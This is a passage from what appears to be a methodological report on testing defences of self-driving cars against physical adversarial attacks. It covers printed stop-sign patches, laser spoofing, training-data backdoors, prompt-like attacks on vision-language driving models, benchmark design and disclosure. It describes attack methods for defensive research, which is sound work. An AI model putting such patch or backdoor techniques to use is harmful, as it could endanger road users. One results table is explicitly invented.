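The team then builds a copy of the track's junction in the simulator and reruns the six cells there, so that it doesn't mistake a difference between junctions for a simulator error. It also prints a colour chart, photographs it with the car's camera and uses the photo to correct the colours when computing the patches. If a patch still fails on the track, the team recomputes it from track images and tries again, as a real attacker could.

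To compare rankings as well as scores, the team adds two published defences, A and B. It tests four versions of the software (one undefended and one with each of the three defences) with three signs (clean, noisy patch and natural-looking patch), five times in each of the six cells. This takes 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 360 runs. Testing each defence against a patch adapted to it adds 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 runs. At six minutes each, the 450 runs take 45 hours. The following violation rates for the noisy patch are invented.

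| Software | Simulation | Track |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 57% (17 of 30) |
| Masking program | 10% | 27% (8 of 30) |
| Defence A | 20% | 13% (4 of 30) |
| Defence B | 45% | 40% (12 of 30) |

The simulator exaggerated both the patch's effect on the undefended car and the benefit of the masking program, which prevented seven of every eight violations in simulation but only about half on the track. These errors are hard to see in the average over the four versions, which is 39% in simulation and 34% on the track.

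The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs. They disagree on whether the masking program is better than defence A, but the difference between 8 violations and 4 could easily be chance, so the team should run those two versions again before it reports a reversal. A test of this size can reveal only large errors. For example, 15 violations in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate from 31% to 69%.

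The logs can help explain a mismatch. If the detector misses the sign equally often in simulation and on the track but the car stops later on the track, the likely cause is the brakes or a delay. If the mask covers less of the patch on the track than in simulation, the simulated images are probably wrong. After correcting the simulator, the team needs to check it against new track runs in other cells, because a correction made to fit six cells will naturally match those six.

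The team labels each published simulated result as confirmed, contradicted or unchecked. The unchecked results include all those from runs in fog, at 30 or 50 km/h, in the three extra cells, or with smooth patches or plain strips. A good match between simulated and physical results at 20, 40 and 60 km/h would give some reason to trust the simulated results at 30 and 50 km/h, but hardly any reason to trust those in fog.

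### Safety and disclosure

A test car that misses a stop sign needs an empty road ahead. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the safety driver starts to react only when it reaches the line, takes 1.5 seconds to apply the brakes and then slows the car at 6 m/s², it stops 48 metres past the line, and farther on a wet road. The team keeps that stretch and the crossing road clear, and uses soft dummies if a test needs pedestrians or other vehicles. The team also covers the patched sign between runs, keeps it out of view of public roads and accounts for every printed patch at the end of the day.

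Laser attacks need further precautions. For the vehicle tests in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), the team had exclusive use of a private road, kept other people away and put a licensed driver in the car. Anyone the laser might reach wore protective goggles. In tests that used the laser to hide objects from the lidar, the team limited the car's speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. Low speeds are safer, but the results may not hold at normal speeds, so a benchmark should report the test speed with each result.

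If a test exposes a weakness in a commercial product, the team should tell the manufacturer before publishing and allow time for a fix. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported their two successful attacks to the maker of the vulnerable car. As part of their agreement with the companies, they list five car models and say only that they tested four of them. This protects the manufacturers, but owners can't find out whether their car is affected, and other researchers can't repeat the test on the same model. A benchmark team could instead name the product and software version once a fix is available. Until then, it can publish its methods and scores but share the patch files only with testers who agree to keep them private, because anyone with a colour printer could use them.

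## What existing benchmarks cover and how to maintain one

The stop-sign team designed its test from scratch. A published benchmark that covered the attacks, conditions and measurements the team needs would have saved much of this work. But most published benchmarks test driving systems, and few compare defences. Any benchmark also goes out of date unless someone maintains it.

### Benchmarks that test driving systems

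SafeBench (Xu et al., 2022) starts from eight situations that often precede crashes, such as an unprotected left turn or another driver running a red light. Four algorithms generated dangerous versions of each situation on ten routes. Two search freely for harmful movements by other road users, and the other two work within rules or constraints. SafeBench tested four driving algorithms that had been trained in ordinary traffic. One of them, TD3, scored 0.83 out of 1 overall in ordinary scenarios and 0.52 in the dangerous ones.

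The way Xu and colleagues selected the scenarios affects these results. They generated 3,140 and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the four driving algorithms crashed. For scenarios from one of the generating algorithms, this raised the collision rate from 49% to 79%. The selected scenarios are useful for finding failures, but not for estimating how often a car would crash. They also put the original four algorithms at a disadvantage against any new one, because only the original four's crashes determined which scenarios were kept.

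In the main comparison, each driving algorithm received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turn and a signal for a vehicle ahead. None received camera images, so a patch could not mislead them. Xu and colleagues separately attacked perception models. By searching for awkward vehicle positions, they cut the accuracy of one LiDAR model from 0.81 to 0.40, but that of another only from 0.96 to 0.88. They tested no defences and state that track tests are still necessary.

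*RobustE2E* (2024) presents tests of two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and ST-P3, under six white-box attacks and 17 kinds of image degradation. Most of the tests are open-loop. On average, the attacks increased the error in UniAD's planned path from 1.08 to 1.72 metres and in ST-P3's from 1.58 to 2.88. The strongest attack adds noise to the images and to the signals between parts of the network, which only an intruder in the car's computer could alter. In a small closed-loop test in CARLA, noise in the camera images cut ST-P3's average driving score over six experiments from 88 to 30.

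The paper concludes that complete driving systems amplify their models' weaknesses, the opposite of what happened when a tracker or a GPS rule cancelled an attack. Part of the evidence comes from a small robot car that drove on a 6-square-metre course and ran a much simpler model than the two in the main tests. The paper reports this car's driving errors but no failure rates. Amplification is plausible for an end-to-end system with no safeguards, but these tests don't establish it for driving systems in general.

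*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SSDA, which includes both attacks on perception and hostile traffic. In CARLA, a computed patch on a car cut the average precision (AP) of a YOLOv5 detector from 99.8 to 16.5, but a random patch cut it to 24.3, so the computation added little. With another detector on another map, the random patch cut AP only from 99.3 to 95.9, while the computed one cut it to 73.6. A team therefore needs to test a random patch as a control for every detector and location.

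In the traffic tests, another vehicle trained to cause collisions raised the collision rate of a learned driving program from 34% to 81% in one simulated town, and that of CARLA's rule-based autopilot from 1% to 17%. The paper reports no runs in which a car drives with an attacked detector, so it can't show which of the perception errors matter.

Safety2Drive, a related benchmark by Li and colleagues, contains 70 test items based on standards and regulations. The published experiments use eight of them, each in ten variants. Besides patches and altered sensor data, the attacks include a backdoor, in which the attacker plants altered images in the training data so that a particular pattern later triggers false detections. The backdoor cut the detector's AP from 81 to 52. The benchmark also scores four complete driving systems, but not under attack.

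LMDrive, the only one of the four built on a language model, had the highest driving score and no infractions, which Li and colleagues attribute to its understanding of the scene. It finished the route without an infraction in five of the eight items. But when a pedestrian crossed suddenly or a car cut in, it completed only 2% of the route, so it had few chances to commit an infraction.

*A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the attacker can only drive another vehicle. It was presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026 and runs in the MetaDrive simulator. The attacker has no access to the victim's software and has to drive in physically possible ways. Users can test driving programs and train new attackers. They could train one against a defended car, which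 would be an adaptive attack. In preliminary motorway tests, a trained attacker raised the victim's failure rate by 10 percentage points. By the formula for unpaired runs, a team would need about 200 runs per arm to detect a rise of that size from a starting rate of 10%, and almost 390 from a starting rate of 40%.

### Benchmarks that compare defences

The table compares these five benchmarks with APDE (the patch-defence benchmark), PASS (the stop-sign simulation platform) and GWMDriveVLA (which tests driving models on degraded images). It describes the published experiments, not everything the software could do. A dash means that the experiments included no defence, so they could not test adaptive attacks on one or measure its drawbacks.

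| Benchmark | Attack routes | Adaptive attacks | Defences compared | Condition cells | Closed loop | Costs without attack | Physical check | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Other road users; object position and appearance | – | 0 | 8 situations, 10 routes each | Traffic only | – | No | Yes |
| RobustE2E | Image data; signals inside the network | – | 0 | 17 image faults, 5 strengths each | Small test | – | Robot car | Not stated |
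| SSDA | Image data; object surface; other road users | – | 0 | 8 crash situations; 150 junction scenarios | Traffic only | – | No | Not stated |
| Safety2Drive | Image and LiDAR data; object surface; training data | – | 0 | 8 situations, 10 variants each | Only without attack | – | No | Not stated |
| Emamy and colleagues | Other road users | – | 0 | Motorway and other settings | Yes | – | No | Yes |
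| APDE | Object surface | Yes | 11 | None | No | Accuracy, delay | Photographs of printed patches | Yes |
| PASS | Object surface | – | 0 | 45, on one road | Yes | – | Printed sign on a road | Yes |
| GWMDriveVLA | None | – | 0 | 9 image faults | Partly | – | No | Yes |

None of the eight fills every column. APDE is the only one that compares defences, and it does so by scoring perception models, without driving a car. PASS drives a car past attacked signs and lets users plug in a defence, but its published experiment didn't include one. Chen and colleagues also compared defences under several attacks by scoring perception models.

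Combining APDE with PASS would fill most of the gaps, but APDE's patches hide people, so someone would have to compute new ones for stop signs. The slowest defences, such as PAD, couldn't run in a real car.

Newer releases mostly compare models or attacks. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) presents a framework for comparing driving systems built on vision-language models under patch attacks in CARLA. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (2026) compares ordinary detectors with vision-language models on photographs, 999 of them from Waymo's driving data. It counts an attack as successful if the model misses a person wearing a patch or answers in the wrong format. A model that often gets the format wrong would therefore look vulnerable even to a harmless patch, unless testers subtract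 its failures on clean images.

This comparison leaves out benchmarks specific to LiDAR or to data shared between cars, one of which may cover more of the columns. For a camera defence against printed patches, the stop-sign team can reuse PASS's approach to closed-loop testing and APDE's methods for computing patches and running adaptive attacks. The team still has to build its own comparison of defences in traffic.

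### Keeping part of the attack set hidden

Once a benchmark is public, developers will tune their defences to its attacks, even if only by keeping whichever version scores best. The organisers therefore need to include attacks that developers haven't seen, and to replace those attacks regularly.

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest at a computer-vision conference in which 54 teams altered camera images and questions to make a driving model give wrong answers. In the second phase, half of the score came from a different model, which the organisers kept secret. The team that had won the first phase finished fifth, and the team that had come eighteenth finished second. The hidden model can't explain all of this change, because the scenes were also new and teams had changed their methods, but the result is still a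 good reason not to rely on a ranking from a single known model. The contest scored answers to questions, not driving, and it didn't include defences.

Hidden attacks also become less useful if developers can test against them too often. The contest allowed two submissions a day, for a total of up to 40 in the second phase. Suppose developers submit 40 versions of a defence, all with a true violation rate of 20%, and the organisers test each in 300 independent runs. The best version will score about 15% by chance. Limiting developers to one submission per release would prevent this, and the organisers should publish every result so that developers can't report only their best.

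*AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with online business software, has a written renewal policy. The organisers hold out about 20% of the non-public scenarios. With each major version, they move these into the ordinary non-public set and add new held-out ones. The held-out scenarios cover every type of attack, so the results can show whether developers have tuned a defence to particular scenarios, but not how it copes with an unfamiliar type of attack. The stop-sign team holds out whole families for that reason.

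A new hidden set may be harder than the last one, which would make new defences look worse than old ones. Suppose an old defence has a violation rate of 20% on the first set, and a new defence has 25% on the second. If the organisers also run the old defence on the second set and get 35%, the new defence is better. They should test several old defences on each new set before publishing any comparison across versions.

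### Running new attacks on old defences

A defence's score can become misleading even if the defence doesn't change. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark for programs that defend computer networks. One defender scored −136 against the standard attacker and −843 against another attacker on the same random seeds (higher is better). Three published tables rank defenders by their results against the standard attacker alone, and none lists that attacker next to the scores. A driving benchmark should show the attack set's version and the date of the last test beside every score.

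Developers should submit a copy of their defence that runs without their help and includes all the software it needs, so that the organisers can test it again later. Testing one new patch on ten old defences, ten times in each of the stop-sign team's 18 cells, takes 1,800 runs, or 60 hours at two minutes per run. That is manageable for ordinary patches, but an adaptive attack takes far more human work because someone has to study each defence. The organisers could limit adaptive attacks to the leading defences and any in commercial use, and mark the others "not retested".

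### Freezing and archiving versions

Small parts of the test software can determine the result. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined the program that turns a model's planned path into steering in Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes. In some situations, the program spent more than half of all frames steering towards the next point on the route instead of along the model's path. When they removed this behaviour, UniAD's driving score on ten development routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. With the original program, a dummy car that drove at a constant 5 metres a second without using its sensors scored 48.6.

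In a defence test, this program could cancel an attack on the model's steering and make a useless defence look effective. Correcting the program would change the scores of some cars but not others. *AgentRedBench* reserves the last part of its three-part version numbers for corrections that don't materially affect results. A change of more than 33 points requires a new major version and new runs, even if it comes from a steering correction that might look minor.

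Organisers can sometimes correct an error without new runs, but only if they have kept more than the final scores. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mainly measured how long a car stood still. They replaced it with a score per metre driven, which anyone can calculate from recorded trajectories.

Archives can also disappear. Wong and colleagues studied driving systems submitted to the CARLA leaderboard between 2019 and 2023. They report that the leaderboard lost its historical records of those systems' performance when it moved to another website, EvalAI, in 2025. A copy in an independent archive would have preserved the records.

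A benchmark needs to keep trained models as well as code. For GWMDriveVLA, Fu and colleagues reproduced the published score of a driving model called AutoVLA from its released weights (89.6, compared with 89.1 in the original paper). When they trained the model themselves, they reached only 78.0. They didn't run the final stage of training because the weights from an intermediate stage weren't public. Their own software saves a record of each run's settings and code version, along with a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does).

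For every published result, the stop-sign team should archive:

- the simulator, the test software and the graphics driver, with their version numbers
- the driving system and the defence, including trained weights and thresholds
- the patch files, maps, traffic settings and random seeds
- the log of every run, including failed and repeated runs

### A leaderboard for attackers and defenders

Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard in CARLA where some teams would submit attacks and others would submit more robust driving systems. CARLA already gives driving systems a common format for sensor data and commands, so one attack can run against many of them. Another CARLA leaderboard compares driving systems on bias and environmental impact, which sets a precedent for judging more than driving skill. Platforms based on Apollo or Autoware are closer to real cars, but Wong and colleagues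 argue that they take much more work to use.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a small experiment with such a contest, in which an attacker and a defender revised their programs in response to each other. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the attacker had begun to target the new defence itself, which a fixed list of attacks can't do. In 40 simulated driving matches, the car reached its goal in 18, collided in 6 and ran out of time in 16, which the rules counted as ties. If the attacker's goal had been to stop the car, it might have won up to 22 matches instead of 6, so the leaderboard needs a fixed threat model before anyone submits an entry.

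Ranking defences by their worst result would follow the rule used for the stop-sign test. But attackers will concentrate on famous defences, so an obscure one could rank first because nobody has tried to break it. The leaderboard should therefore show how many teams attacked each defence and for how long. The organisers could also reward the first attacker to break each defence, which would draw some effort towards the neglected ones.

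Testing a defence against attackers who know how it works requires its code and weights, which companies may refuse to share. Those companies could enter a separate table for defences that attackers can only query. Results in that table are weaker evidence that a defence works, so the organisers shouldn't merge the two tables.

A benchmark would also need much more computing time than a single team's test. Testing 20 defences against 50 attacks in 18 cells, with ten repeats of each combination, would take 180,000 runs. At two minutes per run, ten computers would need 25 days. Screening the attacks on recorded images first would greatly reduce that time.

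It isn't obvious who should run the leaderboard. Manufacturers have the money and the cars, but also an interest in the results. A university group is more independent, but its funding may end after a few years. A consumer crash-test programme or a government laboratory could run it for longer and has experience with secret or unannounced tests, though it might lack people who can design adaptive attacks. It is probably best for a public body to own the archive and pay for the computers, and for university researchers to prepare the hidden attacks. Nobody who handles those attacks should work on a competing defence.

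The organisers could also require a technical report from every team, as the 2026 contest did. Two teams, in third and seventh place, lost their ranking because they didn't submit one. On a defence leaderboard, this rule would keep anyone from taking first place with a method that others can't examine.

### Publishing working attacks

Other researchers need the attack to check a result, but anyone could print a published patch and stick it on a sign. Wong and colleagues considered the harm from their attacks minimal because, as far as they knew, no deployed vehicle uses the driving systems they attacked. Patches computed on public models also rarely worked in the test of four commercial cars. The danger is greater when a patch works on a car people drive, or on a public model that a manufacturer has adopted.

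Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses in defences. They broke most of the image-classifier defences described earlier, and they needed working code to do it. For attacks on research models, the benefit of publishing both the patches and the code that computes them seems greater than the risk. For an attack that works on a commercial car, the organisers should follow the same disclosure rule as the track-test team.

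Hidden attacks have to stay secret for a while, but the organisers can publish a hash of each hidden file on the first day and the file itself when they retire it. Readers can then check that nobody swapped the files after seeing which defences had entered.

Withholding files gives little protection when a description is enough to repeat the attack. Some of the best teams in the 2026 contest put words or characters into the camera images. Anyone could also copy the stop-sign team's plain strips by cutting coloured vinyl and trying a few positions. The team's natural-looking patches take weeks of work to compute, so keeping those files private would delay a copycat. The team could publish the noisy and smooth patches with its first results. It would release the natural-looking patches once it has a new hidden family to replace them, provided the patches being released don't also fool a car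 on the market. The new family could be patches that resemble rust or dirt.
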